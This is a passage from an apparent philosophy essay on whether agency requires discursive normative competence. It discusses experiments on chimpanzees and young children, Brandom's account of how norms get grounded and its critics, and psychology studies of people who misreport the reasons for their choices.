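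*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, reports two experiments with 15 chimpanzees in each. In both, the chimpanzees tended to switch from their first choice when the weak clue came before the strong one, and to keep it when the strong clue came first. In each experiment, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times.

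An animal could behave like this by going for the most impressive clue and forgetting the rest. To test this, the researchers added a box the chimpanzees knew nothing about, then took away the box with the strong evidence. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence, so they had not forgotten the weaker clue. They might also have simply counted clues. To test that, the researchers either rattled the same piece of food twice or let the animal hear a second piece drop into the box. The chimpanzees tended to prefer the box with the new evidence.

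The remaining experiment undercut a clue without offering a better one. The conference abstract describes a version with 22 chimpanzees. An animal chose a box because it had seen food in it through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen. In one condition the screen had a picture of an apple glued to it, which explained what the animal had seen. In the other it was transparent, so it gave no reason to doubt the clue. In a version with sound, the animal chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could explain the rattle, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf, and it made no detectable difference whether the clue was seen or heard.

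The leaf rules out the explanation that chimpanzees avoid any box that turns out to hold something inedible. They behaved as if they had connected the stone with the noise. This is a little like John in the tie shop, who stops trusting his eyes once he learns what the electric lights do to colours, although John can also tell a customer why he has stopped.

It is less clear whether the chimpanzees were thinking about their reasons. Jan Engelmann, one of Schleihauf's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that their behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. But a chimpanzee might keep a running estimate of how likely each box is to contain food, and lower it when the stone appears, without thinking about its own beliefs. It would still be responding to evidence about evidence, which the bacterium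 does not do.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested self-monitoring more directly. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups and could then trade its choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees took the smaller reward more often when they hadn't been able to see where the food went. They might have been following a rule of thumb about blocked views, so in a second experiment Jones and Call blocked the view every time, varied the number of hiding places, and found the same effect. The chimpanzees were apparently sensitive to the chance that their own guess was wrong. This sensitivity resembles the modest sense that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, which Roskies distinguishes in her reply to Davidson, and it doesn't require a concept of false belief.

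*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when new evidence conflicted with equally strong old evidence, apes and young children looked for more information before deciding. They first checked where they had originally believed the reward was. This is hard to explain if they had only the latest clue in mind.

Other animals have done less well than Schleihauf's chimpanzees. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues had two people indicate the location of a reward to two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person was reliable, and the other was right only half the time. After being misled repeatedly, the children and animals should have been less willing to follow the unreliable person when that person used a new signal. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that they did not distinguish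 between the two people. The task was harder than Schleihauf's in one respect, because the subjects had to work out for themselves that a source was bad, whereas the chimpanzees saw the stone. Even so, an ability that two-year-olds fail to show can hardly be required for being an agent.

### Children who object to a mistake

Babies act long before they can talk. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, an article that shares its title with Korsgaard's book, cite research in which infants between 14 and 18 months old copied what an adult did on purpose but not similar things the adult did by accident. Infants are therefore sensitive to the difference between doing something and having it happen at an age when most have only a few words.

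Rakoczy and colleagues tested whether slightly older children would hold someone else to a rule. An adult showed each child a game with a made-up name, "daxing", in which the player used a bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in by itself, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max said that he was going to dax too, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both ways of moving the block as equally possible, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tilted the board in the same way.

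The researchers tested twenty-four three-year-olds and twenty-four two-year-olds. They separated normative protests, such as "It does not go like this!", from commands, such as "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when Max's act was a mistake, but the two-year-olds didn't. When the researchers counted commands as well, the children as a whole objected more to mistakes, with no significant difference between the two ages.

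A follow-up with another 24 three-year-olds changed only what Max announced. All the children learned a game with building blocks, called daxing. They objected if Max said he was going to dax and then built with the blocks in the ordinary way, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. Disliking what Max did can't explain this, because he did the same thing both times. Twenty-four two-year-olds showed a similar pattern in a simpler game, but they made too few normative protests to analyse, so that result depends on their commands.

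Correcting someone else who breaks a rule is better evidence that a child grasps norms than obeying the rule is. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) explain in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* that a child may conform just to please adults, but that this wouldn't explain why she corrects others. They also found that children can think there is a right way to do a new action even when the adult hasn't used words such as "right" or "must".

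But these children could all talk, and in the follow-up they had to understand Max's announcement to know whether he was making a mistake. The experiments therefore can't show that anyone enforces a rule before having language. Researchers also disagree about how much the experiments show about normative understanding in general. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines the limits of the method. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that children start to develop a practical feel for norms in their first year, through emotional engagement and agreement without words. If so, normative life begins before discourse, although the protests that Rakoczy and colleagues recorded come later.

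### The parts of the competence

Discursive normative competence includes responding to evidence, monitoring oneself and holding others to a standard, and the experiments suggest that an agent can have some of these abilities without the others. The bacterium responds to something like evidence but gives no sign of monitoring itself. The chimpanzees respond to evidence and seem to monitor their choices, but these experiments didn't test whether they would object to another animal's mistake. The two-year-olds objected to Max's mistakes, while others of about the same age went on trusting an unreliable informant. The comparison between toddlers and chimpanzees is rough because their tasks were so different, but the experiments still give little reason to think that the abilities arrive together.

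The conference abstract describes one experiment in which chimpanzees did something a little like scorekeeping. After a chimpanzee chose a location, a competitor made the opposite choice. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it couldn't see what the evidence was. The 22 animals changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none. This looks like treating another as entitled to a view. But a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred, so the support is much weaker than in the other experiments. The chimpanzees might also just have learned to follow anyone who has had a good look.

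A defender could make one of these abilities the test of agency, but any choice would exclude some creatures that plainly act. If the test is self-monitoring, the chimpanzee is an agent and the spider probably isn't. Requiring the ability to correct others would include the two-year-old but might exclude the 14-month-old, who already reaches for things and gets them.

### Whether a lesser kind of agency saves the requirement

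Followers of Brandom can use his regress argument to reply that these creatures have only the intentionality that observers ascribe to them. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar regress argument. If a system were an individual only because an observer drew a line around it, they argue, we would need another observer to make the first one an individual, and so on. So some system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer. Their regress can stop at a living cell, whereas Brandom's stops at a community of speakers. This suggests that a creature can have an end, and fail to reach it, without anyone ascribing that end to it. It doesn't refute Brandom, because a cell can maintain its own boundary without having thoughts about anything. But a minimal agent needs only an end that it can fail to reach, so the reply fails for the bacterium and the spider.

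The reply is stronger about what the chimpanzee believes. "A stone made that noise" is our sentence, and Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition, told Scientific American that it is unclear how animals without language could represent such propositions. They might think mainly in pictures. Still, we can explain a heat-seeking missile's turn by its sensor and fins, without mentioning beliefs. To explain why a chimpanzee abandons a box after seeing a stone but not after seeing a leaf, we have to suppose at least that it keeps track of what could have made the noise, which is already a good part of what people mean by having a belief about the noise. The defender could insist that no behaviour short of speech would ever be enough, but then experiments on animals are irrelevant and the position depends entirely on Brandom's argument that original intentionality requires discourse.

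A more generous reply is that animals and infants are agents, but lesser ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action can apparently show genuine agency. A defender can accept this and reserve full agency for those who can answer for what they do. Schleihauf herself sees a large difference here. She suggested to Scientific American that social interaction makes human rationality special, because "We give and ask for reasons."

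If the spider is an agent of even a lesser kind, then discursive normative competence isn't necessary for agency. It is still necessary for discursive agency, but only by definition. The definition may be useful, since there are good reasons to distinguish the agents we can ask for an explanation, but it no longer supports the bounded view. If "agent" means "discursive agent" throughout that argument, premise 1 still holds, but premise 5, that posthumans would be agents, becomes doubtful, because they might be agents only in the way that spiders are.

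Some philosophers, including Matthew Boyle, go further and hold that reason transforms the powers we share with other animals rather than adding to them, so that a woman reaching for a cup is doing a different sort of thing from a monkey reaching for a fruit. This is more than a definition. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* argues that rational action presupposes a more basic power to start and control one's own movements. Boyle could agree and add that reason changes this power too, but then he would have to say what a three-year-old's reaching has that it lacked a year earlier. Rakoczy and colleagues found no sudden break between the two ages, since the two-year-olds behaved much as the three-year-olds did, only less explicitly. A gradual change can still produce a difference in kind, as the change from day to night does, but Boyle would need to describe the difference.

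The defender has a better case about the standards themselves. A bacterium's standard comes from what it needs to stay alive, and a cell that swims the wrong way will eventually starve. A puppet that tilts the board in a game of daxing faces no such consequence. Tilting the board is a mistake only because people treat it as one, and it is not obvious how their treating it that way can make it a mistake.

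## A ticket-taker at a door and the problem of grounding norms

Brandom has to explain how norms could have started. On his view, creatures can have thoughts with content only if they take part in a practice that has norms, and norms exist only because creatures treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. If treating a performance as incorrect already required a thought with content, no such practice could have begun, just as a club that admits members only by a vote of existing members could not get its first members that way. Brandom accepts that some creatures did start, writing that there were animals without language before there were animals with it, and that the latter "did not arise by magic".

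Hattiangadi (2003) explains in *Making it Implicit* that Brandom's early hominids, who have norms but no concepts, are a model of what a community must be like for its members to count as talking, so his account doesn't have to be true history. The model can use only abilities that creatures without thoughts could have had, and it has to explain what makes them follow one norm and not another. Roden calls this the norm-grounding problem.

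Brandom ties content to discourse because he thinks discourse explains content, so the discourse requirement depends on solving the problem of grounding norms. If his explanation works only for creatures that already think, thought may have come first, and a creature might think without ever taking part in discourse.

### How a ticket comes to count

In Brandom's model, a ticket-taker at a door lets in people with tickets and keeps everyone else out. He treats a ticket as giving its holder the right to go in, and Brandom thinks that treating it this way gives the holder that right. Brandom writes that the ticket-taker, "by taking the ticket as authorizing, makes it authorizing".

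The ticket holder is entitled to go in because the ticket-taker treats her as entitled. He treats her as entitled because he is disposed to open the door to her and to bar people without tickets. This is the same kind of disposition a thermostat has, so it doesn't require him to think. Brandom explains obligations in a similar way. A recruit who took the Queen's shilling, the coin that sealed enlistment in the British army, became liable to a court martial if he neglected his duties. The early hominids punish one another more crudely, by hitting with sticks.

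The model avoids two simpler views that Brandom rejects. The first is that norms are facts that exist whether or not anyone recognises them, but it is hard to see how animals could have discovered such facts. The second is that people follow norms by having explicit rules in mind. But a girl who adds by following the rule "count the two heaps together" could misunderstand the word "count", so she would need a second rule for understanding it, then a third for understanding the second, without end. Brandom concludes that people follow their most basic norms in practice, without formulating them.

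### Plus and quus

If norms exist in practice, perhaps a norm is just a regularity in what people do. The best-known argument against this comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. We naturally suppose that by "plus" she means addition. But all her answers also fit a function that Kripke calls quus:

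- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Now somebody asks her for 68 plus 57. The correct answer is 125 if she has been adding, but 5 if she has been following quus. Nobody seriously suspects her of following quus, but it is hard to say what makes 125 the correct answer for her. Her past sums cannot settle this, because they fit both functions.

Giving her larger sums doesn't help. If she says 57 plus 40 is 97, she has departed from quus. But Roden defines another function, wuss, which is the same except that the limit is 58.

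| Sum | Plus | Quus | Wuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 57 and 40 | 97 | 5 | 97 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 5 |

However many sums she does, there will be a function of this kind whose limit is higher than any number she has used. The same problem arises with words. Roden also invents the word "shmorse", which applies to horses that someone observes before the year 30,000 and to cats that nobody observes before then. Every time someone has called a horse a horse, their use of the word has also fitted "shmorse". Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result.

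Dispositions seem more promising than past behaviour because they cover sums that the woman has never done. Perhaps she means plus because she would say 125 if somebody asked her to add 68 and 57. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she forgets to carry when she is tired, and would then say 115. If her dispositions determine which rule she is following, 115 is correct for her when she is tired, and she is faultlessly following a strange rule. Brandom rejects the dispositional account because people cannot act against their own dispositions, so the account leaves no way for them to break a rule.

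One could reply that only the answers she gives when rested and careful count. This would work if we could pick out the right conditions without already knowing which answers are correct. Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly. But since Brandom does dismiss them, he cannot use them to explain what the ticket-taker is doing.

### Three more rules for the same door

Suppose four people born nearby come to the door with tickets one evening, and two people come without tickets. The ticket-taker lets in the four and keeps out the two. The obvious rule is that ticket-holders may enter, but Roden gives three other rules the ticket-taker might be enforcing, well or badly. The rules differ on what he should do when a ticket-holder arrives from another country.

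| Rule | Letting in the four | Keeping out the two | The foreign ticket-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket-holders may enter | Correct | Correct | Should get in |
| Anyone may enter | Correct | Mistaken | Should get in |
| Nobody may enter | Mistaken | Correct | Should stay out |
| Ticket-holders born within five miles may enter | Correct | Correct | Should stay out |

The birthplace rule fits everything the ticket-taker did. The rules that admit anyone or nobody fit only if he made some mistakes, but Brandom can't exclude them for that reason, because he insists that people can break the norms they are under.

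Adding a manager who docks the ticket-taker's pay whenever he opens the door to the wrong person doesn't help, because the manager's deductions are also behaviour that fits many rules. Brandom himself makes this point in *Making It Explicit*, where he denies that a set of responses to other people's responses singles out one regularity as the one being reinforced.

Hattiangadi uses the point against Brandom's own account by imagining two of the early hominids, John and Emma. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red". Later, Emma punishes him. On Brandom's account she has held him to a commitment, but nothing about the punishment shows which one. It might be a commitment to the thing's not being blue, or to its not being grue, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Roden reports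 that Dennett makes a similar argument in an essay on Brandom's book.

Emma could settle it if she could think that John had committed himself to the thing's not being blue. But then she would be making a judgment with content, and the model was supposed to explain how such judgments are possible. Hattiangadi adds that Emma's judgment would itself have to be correct or incorrect. If she needed to grasp a rule to judge correctly, the regress of rules would start again. Brandom therefore faces a dilemma, because if the hominids have only dispositions, they follow no particular norm, and if they make judgments, his account assumes what it is supposed to explain.

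A defender might compare entitlements to money. A banknote is worth ten pounds because people treat it as worth ten pounds, and there is nothing mysterious about that. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whose criticism Hattiangadi summarises, replies that we can easily explain money by appealing to what people believe and expect when they accept it. Brandom can't appeal to beliefs to explain entitlements, because he is trying to explain the content of beliefs. *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach 2012) quotes another of Rosen's comparisons. If norms are whatever people correctly take them to be, the account is no more helpful than saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if someone correctly attributes it to Vermeer.

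### An ideal interpreter

Anyone who watched the ticket-taker would say that he cares about tickets and not about birthplaces, and perhaps that is enough for him to count as following a norm about tickets. On this proposal, he follows a norm if people like us would properly interpret him as following it, or if an ideally rational interpreter who knew all about his behaviour would.

Hattiangadi agrees that this makes sense of what an anthropologist does in a distant community. The behaviour the anthropologist sees fits many norms, so she uses her own standards to choose between them. But Brandom's hominids are supposed to have norms before anyone can put a norm into words. If they have norms only because we describe them in normative words, their norms depend on the words that were supposed to come later. Roden adds that Brandom's own complaint about Dennett, that he never explained what it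 takes to be an interpreter, also applies to this proposal. Calling the interpreter "ideal" makes this worse, since an ideal interpreter is presumably one who interprets correctly.

Brandom answers part of this by saying that, on the right interpretation of a community, its members' own activity gives content to what they do, rather than the interpreter's. This may be true, but it doesn't help us choose between interpretations. Someone who thinks the ticket-taker is enforcing the birthplace rule could also say that the ticket-taker's own activity makes it the rule.

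A blog post that replies to Roden, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), suggests that Brandom could settle for less than a single exact norm. Fewer rules fit as we consider first what the ticket-taker does, then what he would do in other circumstances, and then how others correct him. For example, if he would let in the foreign ticket-holder, the birthplace rule no longer fits unless he would be making a mistake. The norm may eventually be definite enough for us to say he has one, even though some indeterminacy remains.

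This is probably close to how people decide what someone's rule is. But an unlimited number of rules will still fit, so we need a reason to ignore the strange ones. Simplicity is the natural candidate. Quus looks more complicated than plus, but this may be because we define quus in terms of plus. If "simple" means simple to creatures like us, then which rule someone is following again depends on an interpreter.

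### Dispositions as real states

"Rules and Powers" (1998), by C. B. Martin and John Heil, defends dispositions. As Roden explains their view, a disposition is a real state of a person, not merely a summary of what she would do in various circumstances. Something can prevent it from showing, much as damp can stop a match from lighting. So two people might both say 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, although one is disposed to follow plus and the other quus. The second person has made a mistake by his own rule, because something blocked his disposition.

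This answers Brandom's objection that dispositions leave no room for error. The tired woman is still disposed to add, but her tiredness interferes. The view also gives a reason to reject the birthplace rule, because whatever makes the ticket-taker open the door presumably responds to tickets and not to where people were born.

Its implications for forgeries are less clear. Suppose the ticket-taker would let in anyone with a very good forgery. He may be disposed to admit people with genuine tickets, and the forger's skill may stop that disposition from working properly. Or he may be disposed to admit anyone whose card looks right, in which case he has made no mistake. We would call it a mistake because we know what tickets are for, but Martin and Heil would have to find something in the ticket-taker himself that settles which disposition he has.

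Still, I would expect this repair to do best if it could answer such questions, because it doesn't assume that anybody already has thoughts. Hattiangadi ends her article by recommending that philosophers look again at dispositions, which she thinks would provide a foundation for Brandom's theory of content if they can determine norms after all.

The foundation would be less social than Brandom's, though. If the woman's own disposition makes 125 correct, it does so even if nobody ever corrects her. The same could be true of an animal that sorts its food and sometimes sorts it wrongly. Brandom could reply that such an animal has a standard but no concepts, because it draws no inferences. He would then need a separate argument that only creatures that exchange reasons can draw inferences.

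### Two people who expect things of each other

Joseph Heath, in a 2001 French article on Brandom, tries to derive norms from the relation between two individuals. One acts and expects the other to sanction her if she acts wrongly. The other is disposed to do so, and she recognises this. Over time they settle into a single pattern. At the door, visitors learn to hold out their tickets because they expect to be turned away otherwise, and the ticket-taker comes to expect tickets from them. Heath thinks we may then say they share a norm.

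This is a plausible account of how two people who can already think might arrive at a new norm. Roden objects that expecting something is already an intentional state, so the account can't explain how intentional states arose. If we remove the expectations, we have only two systems that affect each other until their behaviour converges. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can do that, and nobody thinks a clock has broken a norm when it falls out of step.

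In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019) uses other parts of Heath's article to argue that Hattiangadi's picture of sanctions is too crude. An external sanction, such as a blow with a stick, changes someone's behaviour by hurting him. An internal sanction changes what he is entitled to do. Brandom's example is a community that forbids an offender to attend its weekly festival. Breaking one norm is then punished by a change in what the offender may do under another, without any blow. Even a blow can become a move in the game if both people expect it as a response to a certain kind of wrong move. Salis concludes that only an outsider needs to ask what someone was punished for, because participants in the practice already know.

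He is right that an internal sanction has a definite meaning for people who already know what a festival is and who may attend. But creatures without thoughts could only keep the offender away by doing something like standing in his path, which would fit many rules, just as the ticket-taker's behaviour does. They also couldn't know from the inside which rule it was, because knowing that is a thought. Salis answers that we shouldn't try to explain internal sanctions in terms of physical behaviour.

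### Norms all the way down

This answer draws on Brandom's phrase "norms all the way down". On this view, we can describe how one norm depends on others, but we never reach a level where there are only movements and dispositions. Salis thinks demanding such a level is mere prejudice. People who explain everything by causes also use notions that nobody has reduced to anything simpler, such as necessity and disposition. If they can take those as basic, he sees no reason why others can't do the same with permission and entitlement.

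I think this is a reasonable position about norms. One can believe that evolution and upbringing produced creatures that follow norms without believing that biology can explain what it is for an answer to be correct. But the position helps Brandom less than it seems. Hattiangadi points out that Brandom promises to meet the demands on any account that arise from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, and that he explains norms by attitudes and attitudes by dispositions to sanction. McDowell can decline to give such an explanation because he argues that the demand for one rests on a mistake, but Brandom offers no such argument.

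The discourse requirement is also harder to defend if we can't say what norms consist in, because it is then harder to show that the norms that give thoughts their content can exist only among creatures that talk. Someone else could treat as basic the standard by which a hawk that misses its prey has hunted badly, and add that the hawk's perceptions can be correct or incorrect too. Brandom would deny that this gives the hawk concepts, but he could no longer support the denial by showing how concepts arise from discourse and nothing else.

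Kiesselbach accepts that Brandom's account is circular, but argues that the circle is harmless. When we say that the ticket-taker was wrong to let somebody in, we are describing him and also expressing our own attitude. Others may object to that attitude, and through many such exchanges people's responses come closer together. Philosophers who write about norms take part in this process too. So the circle belongs to the practice, in which attitudes keep adjusting to one another, and isn't a fault in the explanation.

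This seems to me a good description of what people do when they correct each other. Somebody who says "You can't let him in without a ticket" usually wants to change what happens at the door. But the description leaves a gap. If the word "norm" helps us adjust our responses to those of others, we will find it useful for creatures whose responses we can adjust to. There might be creatures whose responses nobody could adjust to, and it wouldn't follow that they have no thoughts or aren't agents.

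### Judges and precedents

Brandom returned to the problem in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. There he emphasises how people look back on earlier decisions. A judge has to apply the law as she finds it, but the earlier cases don't settle every new one. She selects and arranges the precedents so that they seem to reveal, step by step, a rule that was "implicit all along", and she may decide that some of them were mistakes. Later judges will do the same with her decisions.

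*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* reads this as an answer to the gerrymandering objection. The answer is ingenious because it makes use of the indeterminacy. Suppose a new ticket-taker finds in the records that his predecessor let in ticket-holders and, once, a child without a ticket. He might decide that admitting the child was a mistake, or that the rule had always been that ticket-holders and their children could enter. The past fits both, so he has a real choice, but he isn't free to say anything he likes.

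The same idea applies to intentions. In *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention*, Levine (2022) discusses a man who sets out to burn down a blue house and also burns down the red house next to it. Hegel holds that the red house is part of what the man intended, because anyone ought to know that fire spreads. According to Levine, Brandom goes further and includes every consequence of the act, even those nobody could have foreseen. Levine objects that this loses Hegel's distinction between what the man should have expected and what was accidental.

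If so, a similar worry applies to norms. A norm is supposed to guide people when they act, but the first ticket-taker couldn't consult a rule that his successor would work out years later. Brandom can say that the first ticket-taker had a rough rule, which his successor made more exact. But then the rough rule must already have excluded some things, and we still need to know how.

Different people may also look back and find different rules. Brandom (2026), writing about how philosophers tell the history of their subject, accepts that interpretations will differ at any one time, with rival canons and heroes. This does no great harm in philosophy, where people can carry on disagreeing. In law a higher court can settle the disagreement, but only because people already accept the norm that its decisions are binding.

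The deepest difficulty is that a judge can already think. She compares cases, gives reasons and notices inconsistencies. Brandom's later account therefore shows convincingly how people who have norms can make them clearer, but not how creatures without thoughts came to think. Kiesselbach, who defends Brandom, says in a note that Brandom's basic strategy is the same in his earlier and later work, so if the earlier account is viciously circular, the later, historical one is too.

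### What follows if the repairs fail

None of these repairs gives Brandom everything he needs, although work on dispositions may yet do so. Even if they all fail, that wouldn't show that there are no norms, since the woman who says that 68 plus 57 is 115 has still made a mistake. It also wouldn't show that Brandom is wrong about the commitments of people who already talk, which are the subject of most of *Making It Explicit*.

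If Brandom can't solve the gerrymandering problem for speakers, it also doesn't follow that there are agents without discourse, because the problem arises for thoughts of every sort, including those of animals. A frog will snap at a fly and at a small dark pellet, so anyone who says that the frog has a thought about flies has to explain why it isn't a thought about small dark things. The case for minimal agents doesn't depend on solving this problem, since a bacterium that swims away from food will starve whichever rule we use to describe its swimming.

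The failure weakens the claim to know that all agents, including ones nobody has met, must take part in discourse. Brandom's theory seemed to support that claim because it promised to show how discourse gives thoughts their content. If the theory has to start with creatures that can already judge, it shows at most that discourse and thought go together in human beings. They might still always have to go together for some other reason, and Davidson argues for one. But Roden is right that a theory that can't specify who could be an interpreter can't set limits on what future agents will be like. He also doubts that people could supply those limits by reflecting on practices they understand so poorly.

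## People and language models that misreport their own reasons

Roden thinks people know surprisingly little about what they are doing when they interpret and assess one another, even though they do it all day. He reached this view through an argument in *Nature's Dark Domain* (2013) that some features of experience are dark, meaning that even later reflection doesn't reveal their nature.

### Colours, notes and the flow of time

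Roden's simplest example is colour. He cites an estimate that people can tell apart about ten million differences of colour, although they have only about thirty words for colours. More words wouldn't let people name all these differences, because people can't remember such fine ones, as the two white paint cards showed. Similarly, the average listener can distinguish more than a thousand differences of pitch, but even trained musicians can name far fewer intervals. When they name one, they often miss errors in tuning about as large as the smallest difference they can hear.

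A dark feature can still affect what people feel and do, and psychologists can study it by asking people to compare samples. In an experiment by George Sperling, people saw twelve letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. They reported seeing all or nearly all of them, but could name only about four. The philosopher Ned Block takes this as evidence that people experience more than they can report. Others think the experience had less detail than people reported. Roden's thesis is compatible with both views, and the participants couldn't determine which was right by thinking back to the experience.

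The philosopher Alva Noë would deny that fine shades are dark. On his view, someone looking at a blue wall can think of other shades by their relation to the one she sees, for example as the blues lighter than this one, so even the finest shade falls under a concept. Roden replies that this assumes very fine shades are ordered in the same way as the coarser ones we can recognise, and that many sounds have no such order. He compares eight seconds of *Concret PH*, which Iannis Xenakis made from tiny grains of sound, with a loop that repeats the first of those seconds eight times. He suspects most listeners could tell the two apart because the loop is obviously repetitive, but this doesn't mean they could recognise the missing sounds elsewhere in the piece.

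These examples mostly show the limits of memory. Someone may know what a shade looks like while she is looking at it, even if she forgets it later. Time is a better example for Roden's argument, because attention fails during the experience itself.

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, which describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. He asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. He answered that each moment of hearing includes the present note, a trace of the notes just past and an anticipation of what comes next. He also thought that these moments run into one another without gaps. If so, every stretch of experience has this three-part structure, and so does every part of it, however short. Nobody could attend closely enough to check this. If there are gaps, nobody notices them, just as filmgoers don't notice that a film is a series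 of still pictures. Roden concludes that the structure of felt time is dark in either case.

A follower of Husserl could say that she grasps this structure as a rule, just as someone can know that there is a fraction between any two fractions without listing them all. But a mathematician can prove the rule about fractions from the definition of a fraction. Felt time has no such definition, so she would have to find out whether her rule holds over very short intervals, and she can't do that by listening more closely.

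Roden wants neuroscience and cognitive science to supply what introspection can't. In *Discognition*, Steven Shaviro finds Roden's account of dark experience compelling and agrees that reflection alone is not enough. But he questions Roden's remedy, because some experience may be as hard to capture in scientific concepts as in introspective ones.

### From experience to practice

In his 2017 chapter, Roden extends the claim to our practices of interpreting people and holding them to norms. He thinks that having these practices, and knowing a little about them from observation, leaves us ignorant of their underlying nature and of what other kinds of mind are possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

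1. People interpret one another and assess one another by norms.
2. Taking part in these practices tells people little about the nature of the practices.
3. People who know so little about the nature of their practices can't tell, by reflecting on them, which of their features every agent must share.
4. The discourse requirement has no good support apart from such reflection.

So nobody has warrant for the discourse requirement.

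Roden doesn't state premise 4, but he needs it, because someone might otherwise support the requirement in another way, such as surveying many kinds of agent and finding discourse in all of them. The spiders and chimpanzees make that result unlikely.

On Roden's argument, someone who claims that an agent must be able to give and ask for reasons may be right, but she is guessing, like a naturalist who has watched the birds in only one garden.

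Premise 2 doesn't follow from the facts about colour. A shade looks a certain way to one person at one moment, whereas people give reasons aloud, in front of others who can object. Roden supports the premise mainly by arguing that Brandom can't explain how a norm takes hold among creatures without thoughts, but the failure of one theory is weak evidence about what reflection could discover. Grammar gives the premise some independent support. English speakers say "a big red ball" and notice at once that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, yet few can state the rule. Psychologists have also tested whether people know why they make their choices, which bears more directly on giving reasons.

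### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a test disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

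Nisbett and Wilson found errors in both directions. People overlooked things that had influenced them, and cited things that had not.

| What people did | What the researchers varied | What difference it made | How people explained themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 students did a word association task, which included naming a detergent | Whether they had memorised related word pairs, such as "ocean-moon" for Tide | Such pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20% | They almost never mentioned the pairs, but said things like "My mother uses Tide" |
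| Students rated a teacher with a European accent | Whether he was warm or cold in an interview | Most who saw him being warm found his accent attractive, and most who saw him being cold found it irritating | Those who saw him being cold said that disliking his accent had made them like him less |
| 152 students read part of a novel in which a baby drowns | Whether it included a description of the baby's messy crib | None that the researchers could detect | 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the emotional impact |
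| 90 students watched a documentary | Whether a power saw was running in the hall, or the picture was out of focus | None that the researchers could detect | 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings |

Students who hadn't read the novel's description of the crib predicted that it would increase the impact, and their predictions closely matched the reports of those who had read it. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people asked to explain a response apply a general theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. On this account, their explanations are right when the theory is right, just as an outsider's would be.

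Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The word pairs might have been only one of several causes, so students who said they liked Tide might have been naming a more important one. Some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also don't rule out accurate reports under other conditions, for example if people were trained to pay attention and interrupted while deciding.

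Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the related research used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one such study found clear signs that people did know what had influenced them. The critics suggested asking when people know this rather than whether they ever do.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that sceptics expect people to be able to introspect the causes of a decision, when the proper target is the decision process itself. Suppose a woman compares the stockings and picks the last pair because it looks sheerer. She may describe her reasoning correctly without knowing that the pair looked sheerer only because she saw it last.

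This reply protects much self-knowledge, but it fits some of the findings less well. When the students who watched the documentary said that the noise had lowered their ratings, they were making a claim about cause and effect, not describing a train of thought, and the claim was false.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's method reveals errors by comparing groups, so it can't show which particular shopper was wrong about her reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect individuals' errors. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some cases the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand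 over the other photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but still no more than 27% at the time, even when the faces looked unlike each other.

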